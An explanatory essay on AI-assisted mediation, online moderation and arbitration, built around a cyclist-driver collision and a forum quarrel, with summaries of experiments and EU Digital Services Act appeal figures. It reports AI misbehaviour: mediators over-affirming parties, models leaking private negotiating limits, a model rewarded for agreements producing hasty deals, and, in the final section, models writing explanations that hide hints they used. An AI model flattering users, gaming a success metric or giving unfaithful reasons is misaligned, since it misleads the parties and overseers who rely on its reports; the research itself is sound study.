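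But the parties seldom agree on the chances. If the cyclist puts the chance of a "no signal" finding at 90%, she expects an award of $6,500 and won't take less than $5,000. If the driver puts it at 20%, the driver expects to pay $3,000 and won't offer more than $4,500.

| Cyclist's estimate | Driver's estimate | Cyclist's minimum | Driver's maximum | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | $3,500 | $6,500 | $3,500 to $6,500 |
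| 90% | 20% | $5,000 | $4,500 | None |
| 75% | 40% | $4,250 | $5,500 | $4,250 to $5,500 |

The bottom row shows that if a mediator gives both parties a neutral estimate that the chance is about 60%, and each moves only halfway towards that figure, there is a $1,250 range in which they could settle. Neither has to accept that the other was right. The estimate also gives a driver who was only pretending to be confident a respectable reason to offer more.

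Each percentage point of difference between the parties' estimates is worth $50, and settling saves them $3,000, so they can settle if their estimates are no more than 60 points apart. In a state that bars recovery above 50% fault, the cyclist would get either $7,000 or nothing. Each point would then be worth $70, and the parties could not settle if their estimates were more than about 43 points apart.

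Cheaper adjudication also narrows the range of settlements both parties would accept. If an online tribunal cut each party's cost of continuing the dispute to $500, there would no longer be a sum that suits both parties in the bottom row. That is no great loss, since a cheap decision is a good alternative to a settlement, but it means a falling settlement rate isn't always a sign of worse mediation.

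### The chance of a finding and the strength of the evidence

In earlier sections, the 60% was the probability that the driver did not signal. The settlement range depends instead on the probability that a tribunal would find that the driver did not signal, which can be higher or lower because adjudicators weigh the same evidence differently.

Suppose five tribunal members read the same file and put the probability that the driver did not signal at 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75%. The average is 60%, but four of the five would find for the cyclist under the ordinary standard of proof. If the tribunal assigns one member at random, the cyclist's chance of that finding is 80%, her expected award is $6,000 and the range runs from $4,500 to $7,500. A mediator who told her the chance was 60% would steer her towards a settlement $1,000 below her expected award.

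The chance of a finding also depends on things unrelated to what happened, such as whether the pedestrian who saw the car is willing to testify. A developer therefore has to test forecasts of a finding against tribunals' decisions, and estimates of what happened against evidence that turned up later.

### A GPT-5 mediator in a quarrel over a jersey

In their September 2026 experiment, Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI mediator helps people settle. They recruited 164 people to play the seller in the dispute over a basketball jersey, and OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some conversations had a GPT-5 mediator, others had a human mediator recruited online, and the rest had none.

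The two sides had to settle four issues: the refund, the buyer's hostile review, the seller's hostile review and any apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to removing the buyer's review. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund. A seller who cared most about the review could therefore trade a refund for its removal, and both would benefit. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal and got no bonus if the talks failed.

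After each message from the buyer or seller, a smaller version of GPT-5 rated the need to intervene on a scale from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the full model wrote a message. The human mediators worked from nearly the same instructions.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

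Chance could easily produce these differences. The AI mediator's rate was seven points lower than the rate without a mediator, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The experiment could have missed a useful effect, or even a modest harmful one.

The AI mediator had a clearer effect on the sellers' tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before it intervened to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly with a human mediator, or in conversations without a mediator at the points where the model would have intervened. However, another language model scored the emotions. Its scores agreed moderately well with human raters' scores for anger, but hardly at all for fear and sadness, which also counted as negative.

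The AI mediator also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it proposed either a full refund for the returned jersey, with the buyer paying the postage, or a partial refund with both reviews updated. In a typical message, a human mediator said that both sides would have to make some compromises but didn't name any.

Better trades should leave the two sides with more points in total. When the buyer and seller had similar priorities, there was little to trade. As their priorities diverged, the AI mediator's results improved relative to the humans', but this pattern fell just short of statistical significance for the combined points (p = 0.056). It was significant for the sellers' points but not for the buyers'.

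The experiment has three important limits. Every dispute was between a human seller and an AI buyer, and two angry people may behave differently. The human mediators had no professional training, so the results don't show how GPT-5 would compare with an experienced mediator. Both kinds of mediator could also see how the parties had divided their 100 points, information that real parties often hide.

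That access may account for much of the AI mediator's skill at finding trades. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents either bargained directly or had an AI mediator propose a trade, which they could accept or reject. With complete information about what each side valued, the mediator came close to the largest possible total gain. With little information, the agents did better bargaining directly, because they could learn as they went.

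Sellers also learned only afterwards which of the others in the conversation were AI. *AI and Mediation* (McLaughlin, 2026), a presentation on the state of the evidence, cites nine studies with 6,282 participants in which AI-written empathy had a significantly weaker effect on people who knew a machine had written it. A real service has to tell the parties when they are talking to an AI, so its calming effect may be smaller.

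### Earlier studies and simulated parties

The first comparisons tested whether models could write a sensible message, without checking whether anybody settled. In 2024, Tan and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes. For each one, GPT-4o and a member of the research team chose types of intervention and drafted a message. Evaluators who did not know which was which rated the model's choice of intervention at least as good as the human's in 62% of cases, and its message in 84%. One reason the humans were rated lower is that they often proposed very specific solutions or even said who was at fault. Neither the researchers who wrote the human messages nor the evaluators had any mediation experience, and the model is now old.

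*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a live test. When 106 people each compared a message from GPT-4 with one from a novice human mediator, 71 preferred GPT-4's. The researchers then collected 98 jersey disputes with human mediators and worked out afterwards where GPT-4o would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was most like the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The trend linking similar timing to fewer impasses was not quite significant (p = 0.08), but impasses were significantly less common when the human intervened for the same reasons as the model.

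This doesn't show that acting like the model caused the better results. In a calm dispute, both the human and the model would mostly have stayed silent, which counts as similar timing, and calm disputes tend to settle anyway. No AI mediator took part in any of these conversations.

Other researchers have replaced the parties with language models, which makes it easier to run thousands of mediations. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system built from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. All the simulated parties accepted the final proposal in 82% of cases. That rate fell to 11% when the researchers told every party to compete, and to 36% when they instead rewrote the disputes to add or emphasise misconduct such as deception.

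In *ProMediConv* (September 2026), Wei, Li and colleagues reconstructed 972 Chinese mediations from published casebooks and used them to train a small model. It reached agreement in 90.7% of test cases, more than any other model they tried, but the others were small or old. Again, language models played the parties, and another model judged whether the mediation had succeeded.

Such rates are weak evidence of how often real people would settle, because a simulated party loses no money by agreeing. The simulations are more useful for comparing conditions, and both show a problem with measuring success by agreement. When Chen and colleagues told all parties to be accommodating, agreement rose from 82% to 97%, but the parties' satisfaction fell slightly. Wei and colleagues found that mediators sometimes produced a quick agreement that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. Rewarding their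 model for completed mediations raised its success rate from 76.9% to 90.7%, yet the parties' attitudes improved by only about 2% more than before.

### Private conversations with each side

Human mediators often speak to each party alone, and an AI system can hold these separate conversations all at the same time. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had students prepare for a dispute with fictional housemates about chores, guests and noise. Twenty talked to a system based on GPT-4o for eight to ten minutes, and eighteen talked to professional mediators. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The experiment was small, but three months earlier McLaughlin had noted that no study had compared AI with a trained mediator on any task.

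The AI system also affirmed students too readily, with affirmation in 36.6% of its messages compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. On average, students who had talked to the AI system then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important. This matters because a party who cares more about every issue is harder to satisfy. When the system was instructed to challenge vague answers, its affirmation rate fell to 16.8% with another 22 students, but their trust in it no longer rose significantly. Bergen and Kraus did not bring the parties together afterwards, so it is unknown whether either kind of preparation would have led to better settlements.

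A private conversation can also help after the parties have agreed. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one group, once a pair had agreed on a price, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals kept the same price in all but two cases and mostly added practical terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. People in this group rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the group that kept its first deal.

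Fixing the price first encourages honesty. A buyer hides an urgent deadline until the price is fixed, because the seller could use it to charge more. Similarly, the cyclist might agree to $5,000 and only then say that she needs $800 this week to replace the bicycle, while the driver might ask to pay the rest over three months.

Yang and Nyarko tested a friendly sale that involved no accusation. Their comparison group also had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed. Mediating without a finding of blame is still a promising use of AI, because the parties lose only a few minutes if a proposal is bad.

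### Evidence from real disputes

*AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* (Greig, 2025) describes a working mediator's test of a model on the papers from twelve real, anonymised disputes. Prompts led the model to summarise each dispute, list the possible trial outcomes, estimate their probabilities and calculate an expected value, and then asked for a settlement figure. According to Greig, the figure was within 10% of what the parties had agreed in every case.

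However, Greig got this result only after refining the prompts, and reports no test on new cases, so the method may work only on the original twelve. Greig also runs an experimental AI settlement service. Even if the method works on new cases, it predicts what parties will accept, and a claimant who has run out of money may accept less than she deserves.

Several organisations already use such tools. The Singapore International Mediation Centre's MAIA prepares chronologies, tables of the parties' positions and draft settlement agreements. Professionals check these documents, and MAIA does not intervene in sessions. McLaughlin also lists services in California, British Columbia and Australia. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes SAMA in India and +Acordo in Brazil, which go further by suggesting settlements.

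Neither source reports how often users of these services settle, on what terms, or whether they keep to the agreement. Outcome figures from courts are just as hard to find, so the evidence for AI mediation currently comes from role-play and simulation. A useful field trial would randomly assign disputes to an AI mediator or the usual process, compare the number and size of settlements, and check six months later whether respondents had paid.

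### Pressure to settle a sound claim

A settlement range can be unfair to someone with a strong case. Suppose footage makes the cyclist certain to win $7,000. Winning would still cost her $1,500, so she gains by accepting anything above $5,500. A driver who knows this can offer $5,600 and keep $1,400 that he owes her. If she can't afford the $1,500, the driver can offer much less.

The usual reply is correct that she is free to refuse, and that without the settlement she would end up with only $5,500. But that amount depends on the cost of pursuing her claim, which can be lowered. A cheap tribunal or a fee waiver protects her better than anything a mediator can say, because it raises the lowest offer she needs to accept.

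The designer can still avoid adding to the pressure. A system rewarded for agreements will tend to push for them, as the training of Wei and colleagues' model suggests. Hale and Gratch's human mediators could likewise earn a bonus only if the parties settled. A better measure of success would include whether each party still finds the terms acceptable a month later. Before anyone signs, the system should show the claimant her expected award, her likely costs and the offer side by side, and give her several days to decide. If the driver owes $2,000 under either party's account of events, paying that sum early also means she isn't bargaining over the rest while short of money.

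### When one party was abusive

A mediator who avoids blame may treat unequal conduct as equal. In one of Tan and colleagues' invented disputes, one person asked another to delete a picture of them from social media, and the other refused and mocked them. The researcher who wrote the human mediation message said that the picture had to come down because keeping it up without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different image that both would find funny, which meant asking the person who had been mocked to help find one. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message.

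Wei and colleagues list deliberate vagueness as one strategy. In their example, a mediator reassures someone that a quarrel is normal for a young couple and that there is no need to dwell on who is right. This may be kind after an argument about money, but it is dangerous if one of the couple has been hitting the other.

Mediators can reply that being impartial between people doesn't require being impartial about violence. They can leave open whether a driver signalled, because the parties can live with different beliefs about it, but they can't leave open whether somebody is safe. The system should therefore ask each party privately, before any joint conversation, whether the other has threatened them, controls their money or home, or makes them afraid to speak freely. If either says yes, the system should refer the case to a trained person. It doesn't have to decide whether the allegation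 is true, because at this stage it is only deciding not to mediate.

In milder cases, the terms should match what each person did. If one housemate read the other's private messages for months and the other once shouted about it, "both apologise and agree to respect each other" wrongly treats their conduct as equivalent. A promise to stop reading the messages, with a change of passwords, deals with the problem. The housemate who shouted may want to apologise too, but the promise shouldn't depend on it.

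### Keeping confidences

Suppose the cyclist tells the system privately that she would accept $3,500. If it then suggests $3,600, it has in effect told the driver her limit. *MAGPIE* (2025) measured how often AI agents gave away private information while negotiating. When GPT-4 wasn't told which facts were sensitive, it fully revealed 11.0% of the private information and partly revealed or hinted at another 48.8%. GPT-4 is an old model, but *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that a series of offers can reveal a secret limit even if nobody states it. Adding randomness to the offers made an opponent's guesses 43 to 50% less accurate in simulated negotiations.

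A simpler safeguard is for the mediator to base any proposed figure only on material both parties have seen. The $5,000 in the cyclist's case comes from the evidence and the rule on fault, so it reveals nothing about her limit. The system can then ask each party privately to accept or refuse. If they don't both accept, it should say only that there is no agreement. The driver who refused $5,000 then doesn't learn whether the cyclist would have accepted it. Proposing many figures this way would gradually reveal both limits, so the system should make only a few proposals.

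Holding a separate conversation with each party also helps. The model that talks to the driver should have no access to what the cyclist said in private, except for points she has agreed to share. This protects her confidentiality better than giving the model everything she said and instructing it to keep some of it secret.

A confession is harder to handle. If the driver privately admits that the indicator was off, the system can't pass this on, but it also can't keep telling the cyclist that the chance is about 60%. It should urge the driver to disclose the admission or make an offer that reflects it. If the driver refuses, the system should withdraw without giving a reason. The parties need to know this rule before they begin, even though it will make some drivers less candid.

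### Proposals that work as verdicts

People who have no lawyer may mistake a figure from an AI system for a ruling. The cyclist could read "$5,000" as what she is legally owed, although it isn't the correct award under either version of events. Greig worries about the opposite problem, that parties won't take a number seriously if it has no apparent basis. Both problems are plausible, and both are reasons to show the calculation.

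McLaughlin asks whether an AI-generated settlement still counts as preparation if a human mediator presents it without material change. Who drafted the settlement matters little to the parties compared with whether they can refuse it without a penalty. If refusing would raise a party's legal costs, or if a later decision-maker would learn of the refusal, the proposal has some of the force of a decision and needs the same safeguards.

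To help protect the parties' freedom, the system should let them make their own offers first and give its own estimate only if both ask. It should offer at least two packages to choose from, such as $5,000 within a month or $4,700 within a week. It should also state that the figure reflects uncertainty about the signal and isn't a finding that either party was to blame.

### When mediation should stop

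The system should stop mediating at once if a party makes a threat, seems afraid of the other, or no longer seems to understand what they are agreeing to. It should close the joint conversation and call in a person without making another proposal.

The system should also end mediation before delay deprives anyone of a legal remedy. Claimants have a limited time to sue, and a respondent who keeps asking for another week may be waiting for it to run out. The system should ask about legal deadlines at the start and set an end date well before the earliest one. Requests to preserve footage or other evidence should go out on the first day, without waiting to see how the talks go.

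Some people need a finding more than money. An employee accused of theft may want a ruling that clears her name, and a tenant whose landlord keeps everyone's deposit may want a decision that other tenants can use. A confidential payment gives them neither. If a party still wants a finding after hearing the drawbacks of seeking one, the mediator should send the case to an adjudicator.

In an ordinary dispute about money, the mediator can stop when the parties have heard the neutral estimate and exchanged their evidence but still cannot agree on a sum. A settlement saves the cyclist and the driver $3,000 between them, so another session that costs them $800 in total must raise the chance of settling by at least 27 percentage points to be worth holding. An AI session may cost almost nothing, so cost will rarely be a reason to stop, and the designer should set a limit in advance, such as two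 rounds in which neither party moves.

The adjudicator who takes over should receive the list of agreed and disputed points and the evidence, but not the offers or anything said in confidence. An adjudicator who learned that the driver had offered $4,500 might treat the offer as an admission, and drivers would soon stop making offers.

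## Moderating online conflicts in which both sides are to blame

Many quarrels happen in public on a platform, where a moderator deals with them instead of a mediator or an adjudicator. When two forum members start abusing each other and others join in, the moderator has minutes or hours to respond. The moderator's job is to protect the community, and usually neither member is claiming money from the other.

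Unlike the cyclist, a member who reports a message has no burden of proof. The moderator is responsible for finding out what happened. The moderator should not punish anyone unless the evidence shows that they broke a rule, but can slow the argument down without such evidence.

An arbitrator in a traffic dispute may have no record of whether a driver signalled, but a platform normally records every message, so what the two members wrote is seldom in much doubt. However, the person or model deciding the case often sees only a small part of that record.

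### What a reported message leaves out

A report usually flags a single message, which may be a reply to provocation from earlier in the thread or from another thread the week before. The other member may have deleted their worst messages, and some of the quarrel may have taken place in private. One side may also have asked friends to report the other. Forty reports arranged this way are not independent and amount to one complaint, so the message may be no worse than one that was reported once.

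A moderator can recover much of the missing context. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of how digital art communities settle accusations of AI use, cites earlier research in which moderators pooled evidence and reviewed members' histories before deciding whether somebody had broken a norm. A platform can keep deleted messages for a few weeks so that moderators can consult them. The moderator can also ask both members for relevant private messages and check these against the platform's own copies, because screenshots are easy to fake. Searching private messages without the members' consent is a serious intrusion and is hard to justify for anything less than a credible threat.

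### Reversible measures first

A moderator should first stop any ongoing harm, using a measure that is easy to undo. They should then recover the missing context and judge each person's messages separately against the rules before choosing a sanction.

A moderator can reasonably act before the facts are clear because a mistake at this stage does little harm. How sure the moderator needs to be depends on which mistake would do more harm, as with the standard of proof in court. If leaving a real threat visible for a day is nine times as bad as hiding a harmless message for a day, the moderator should hide a message once the chance that it is a threat exceeds 10%. If wrongly suspending a member for a month is three times as bad as wrongly letting one stay, the moderator should suspend a member only when the chance that the suspension is warranted exceeds 75%.

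| Measure | What the moderator must establish first |
|---|---|
| Slow the thread, for example to one post per member every ten minutes | The thread is getting heated |
| Separate two members, so that neither can reply to or message the other | The two keep clashing |
| Hide a message pending review | The message may break a serious rule |
| Issue a formal warning | This member broke a rule |
| Suspend a member | This member broke a rule, how serious it was, and what provoked it |

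The first three measures don't depend on who started the quarrel, but they can still be unfair. Hiding a post on the eve of a vote may take away its author's only chance to influence the result, and separating two members does more harm to the one who relies on the forum for work. Each measure should therefore expire after a day or so unless a moderator renews it, and the notice to both members should say that the measure isn't a finding of fault.

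### An insult, a threat and a report

Suppose A calls B a moron on a cycling forum for how B locks a bicycle, then adds that everyone at their club finds B pathetic. B replies that if A repeats this on Thursday, B will break A's jaw. A deletes the second insult and reports B's message.

Under the forum's rules, members receive a warning for a first insult and a 30-day suspension for threatening violence. Moderators may shorten a suspension by up to ten days if the member was responding to provocation.

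| Approach | Outcome for A | Outcome for B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only the reported message | Nothing | 30-day suspension |
| Treat both alike | 7-day suspension | 7-day suspension |
| Judge each person's messages separately | Warning | 20-day suspension |

A moderator who reads only the reported message is right that B broke a serious rule, because an insult does not excuse a threat. But A's first insult stays on the page, and A learns that provoking people and reporting their replies works. B's suspension is also ten days too long, because the moderator did not consider the provocation.

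Missing context can also make a message look better than it is. If B had publicly written only "See you on Thursday", the message would seem friendly. It would look very different to a moderator who knew that B had privately threatened to break A's jaw.

Suspending both members for a week for "fighting" is a form of false balance. A is suspended for something that normally brings a warning, while B is punished too lightly. Other members will notice, and then somebody who has already traded insults has little more to lose by making a threat, and somebody who receives a threat may not report it if they once replied rudely.

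Moderators who judge the messages separately would warn A for both insults, including the deleted one, because B read it before replying. A may have deleted it out of regret or to hide it, and the timing alone doesn't show which. Moderators should not punish A further for reporting B, since the report was accurate.

A language model that handles a complaint may be sycophantic toward the complainant, who is its user. The model should receive the whole exchange with neutral labels and state which rule, if any, each message broke before anyone asks it about sanctions.

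### Language models in Reddit flame wars

A moderator can also try to calm people down. The mediation experiments described earlier mostly involved two parties already trying to reach a deal. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at flame wars, which are long public exchanges of hostile messages.

The researchers collected 1,834 Reddit posts on games, lifestyle, religion, social justice, sport and technology. Google's Gemini 2.5 rated how likely each post was to contain a flame war and picked out the two users who fought most. They kept 737 threads, including replies from other people who joined in.

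Twelve models then did two tasks. In the first, judgment, a model identified unfair claims, emotional triggers and where the quarrel escalated. In the second, steering, it wrote a message meant to calm the users. Three large models proposed criteria for each thread, a fourth merged them, and human annotators checked the result. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored every answer out of ten against those criteria.

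The average scores ranged only from 7.81, for Llama 3.2 3B, to 8.41, for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All twelve models got their lowest steering scores on religion. Commercial models scored higher on average than open ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that they clearly outperform them. But the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 8.23 and GPT-5 scored 8.21, which suggests that the scoring could not reliably distinguish strong mediators from weak ones.

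To simulate what might happen next, the researchers had a small model write the users' replies to messages from six open models acting as mediators. They report that mediation reduced toxic language but had little effect on how argumentative the users were. However, they published figures only for the mediated conversations, not for the same threads without a mediator, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was. The toxicity scores ranged from 25.42 with Qwen3-4B as mediator to 39.92 with Qwen2.5-7B.

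The comparison with human mediators covered only writing style. The models' messages were longer and much harder to read, while people asked more questions and addressed the users more directly as "you". No Reddit user saw the models' messages, so the study doesn't show whether a model can end a real flame war. A score out of ten also doesn't show whether a model correctly identified who had broken which rule, which a moderator needs to know to choose a sanction. For now, a model is better suited to posting a calming message in a slowed thread while a person reviews the exchange.

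### Juries of users

Some communities have let their own members judge. Riot, the developer of the online team game League of Legends, ran a system called the Tribunal for players whom others had reported hundreds of times over dozens of matches. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) explains that each case combined up to five of those matches, with their full chat logs. Riot removed the players' names, which is a form of blinding. According to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015), about 100 to 150 experienced players voted on each case. The majority decided, and a guilty verdict could bring a ban lasting anywhere from a week to life.

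The Tribunal's design handled two of the problems of missing context well. Reviewers could see what had provoked an abusive message, and one angry team could not bring a case alone, because the reports had to come from many matches. But reviewers voted only on the accused player. Even if they could see in the log that a teammate had started the abuse, that teammate went unpunished unless they had also collected hundreds of reports. Because a case required so many reports, a player could also abuse people for a long time before anyone voted.

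Users may consider such juries better than the current system but worse than a panel of experts. *But Can You Draw It Live?* cites a study by Fan and Zhang in which users considered juries fairer than platforms' existing procedures. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), participants strongly preferred a panel of experts to a jury of users. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet the jurors carefully enough. Both findings concern how fair a process seems and are little evidence of how accurate it is.

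Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyberJurors*, collected 6,000 disputes between buyers and sellers on an online marketplace, each decided by a majority of 17 volunteer jurors. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the jury's verdict in 63.5% of test cases. Sellers won 62.6% of all disputes, so always choosing the seller would have done almost as well. A group of 17 AI jurors that discussed each case and consulted earlier verdicts reached 72.9%.

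The simulated jury agreed with the real one more than 80% of the time when the human vote was lopsided, but it did much worse in close cases. In one set of disputes that people had decided by 11 votes to 6, the AI jurors' first votes matched the human verdict in only 36.8%, and discussion raised this by 9.2 percentage points. A jury's verdict also isn't necessarily the truth, and a vote of 9 to 8 produces an outright winner just as a vote of 17 to 0 does. Sun and colleagues hope later versions will suggest compromises. For a moderator, it would be simpler to ask the jury about each person's conduct separately, so that it can find against both.

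### What EU law requires when a user complains

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's rules must normally tell the user why, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automation.

The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. So does a person whose report the platform rejected, so both sides of a quarrel can complain. In the cycling forum, B could challenge the suspension, and A could have complained if the forum had ignored the threat. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not warrant the measure. Evidence of provocation could therefore affect at least the length of a suspension.

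An automated system may make the first decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not take those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that this does not require a person to read every complaint. They fear that overworked moderators would simply approve the software's decisions, and would rather have experts study samples of decisions and correct the system. Their approach is reasonable given the volume of complaints, but their reading is open to challenge because the rule refers to "decisions". They also think that someone who loses a whole account should generally be able to appeal to a person. When both sides are to blame, the person reviewing the appeal should read the entire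 exchange.

The Act also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. The platform must consider the number of unfounded reports, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention. This helps against coordinated false reporting, but not against someone like A, whose report was true but left out half of what happened.

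A user whose internal complaint fails, or who never filed one, can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. These bodies must be independent of the platforms and normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in highly complex cases. Their decisions are not binding, and the user can still go to court. The smallest companies are generally exempt from the rules on complaints and dispute bodies, which means many independent forums need not offer either.

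### How often reviewers reverse platforms' decisions

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People are more likely to contest decisions that seem wrong, so this is not the error rate of moderation as a whole, but it does show that a first decision is a poor basis for a lasting sanction.

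The dispute bodies' reversal rates are higher. Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report.

That previous report, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), has the more detailed figures, covering April 2025 to March 2026. Nearly half of the decisions for which the centre reviewed the content concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. In harassment and bullying, the category closest to a personal quarrel, the centre overturned 17 of 40 removals and 29 of 79 decisions to leave a post up. That is 39% of the total, much lower than the headline rate. The numbers are small, but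 they suggest that the headline rate overstates how often platforms misjudge quarrels.

In 7,378 of the centre's cases that year, out of about 10,300 (72%), the platform did not supply the material, so the centre found for the user by default without judging the content. The German body User Rights had a similar problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified, but only 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review. Two of the paper's authors work for User Rights.

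Even a cooperative platform may not send enough context to judge a quarrel. In suspension cases, Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last piece of content that allegedly broke the rules. In the forum example, that would be B's threat without A's insults. Users have not always been able to supply the missing context themselves. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing to Facebook and Instagram could not explain their reasons or attach evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding a promise by Meta, which owns both platforms, to add a text box and allow up to three files. Meta has four months to comply. Three files may be enough for B to show A's insults, though a platform that already holds the thread could attach it.

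Winning a dispute often changes nothing for the complainant. At User Rights, complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, treats the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions as two of the system's main problem areas.

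All eleven certified bodies are currently free for users, and platforms bear the cost whoever wins. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that this rewards bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well. It cites a laboratory experiment in which outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate, but complainants in the experiment paid a fee, refunded if they won, and the result was binding. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei work with an industry group of platforms, and a fee would deter some users with good cases. Still, free complaints let two feuding members continue their quarrel at the platform's expense. A refundable fee of a few euros for repeat complainants would be a fair compromise.

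Outside review comes too late to shorten a brief suspension. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision in the year to March 2026, and has since cut about two weeks from that. B's 20-day suspension would end long before a ruling. A successful challenge could still clear B's record, which matters if the forum punishes repeat offenders more severely.

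## Giving reasons, human review and the right to challenge

A party can refuse a settlement but not an award, so whoever imposes an outcome owes the loser an explanation. If an arbitrator orders the driver to pay $7,000 when a different finding would have reduced the amount to $2,000, the driver needs to know what the arbitrator found, what supported that finding and what could overturn it.

In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) argue that every step of a legal decision must be justifiable, so that the parties, higher courts and the public can check it. They also point out that a system that decides on weak evidence, without applying the burden of proof, bypasses a basic part of procedural justice. Written reasons let a reader see whether the decision-maker applied the burden of proof.

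### What the decision should contain

A decision on unclear facts should begin with the facts that both parties have confirmed. For each disputed fact, it should give the finding, the evidence on both sides and how sure the decision-maker is. If the evidence did not settle a point, the decision should say so and name the party who had to prove it. It should give a separate reason for each party's percentage of fault, based on what that party did. It should also state what new evidence would change the result, which judges rarely do.

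Suppose the cyclist and the driver have agreed to arbitrate under California law, with a right to have a second arbitrator review the award. No footage has turned up. The decision could be as short as this.

> The cyclist claims $10,000 from the driver after a collision. Under California law, her own share of fault reduces her award. The parties agree that the driver turned across the cyclist's path at dusk, that her bicycle had no light, and that her loss is $10,000. They dispute whether the driver signalled, and I have no good reason to prefer either account. A pedestrian who knows neither of them says that the indicator was off, but the pedestrian could have missed it in that light, so I put the probability that the driver did not signal at about 60%. The cyclist had to show that this was more likely than not, and she has narrowly done so. Nobody gave evidence of the cyclist's speed. The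 driver would have had to prove that she was riding too fast, so I assume that she was not. The driver bears 70% of the fault for turning without signalling and without looking properly, and a signal would probably have given the cyclist time to brake. The cyclist bears 30% because riding without a light made her harder to see. The driver must therefore pay her $7,000. Footage of the indicator flashing would reduce the award to $2,000. So would proof that the pedestrian could not see the indicator, because the evidence would then be evenly balanced. Proof that street lamps lit the junction brightly would reduce the cyclist's share of fault. An AI system prepared a chronology and a draft, but I recorded my finding on the signal and my division of fault before reading the draft. Within 30 days, either party may ask a different arbitrator to review any disputed finding.

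The driver can see from this that the case depended on the pedestrian's account, and can go back to the junction to check what she could have seen.

Arbitrators who admit to being only 60% confident will probably face a few more challenges, and some will worry about this. But the driver already knows that the evidence was thin, and an award that sounded certain would overstate the arbitrator's confidence.

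### Why fluent reasons may not be the real ones

A language model can produce a decision with sensible reasons in seconds, but those reasons don't show how it reached its answer. It writes explanations as it writes anything else, by producing likely text, and it has no reliable record of its own workings to draw on. If it gives the verdict first, the explanation that follows is a justification of that verdict.

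Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions for models that reason in writing before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both are old models, and newer ones may disclose more, but nobody should assume that a particular system does without testing it.

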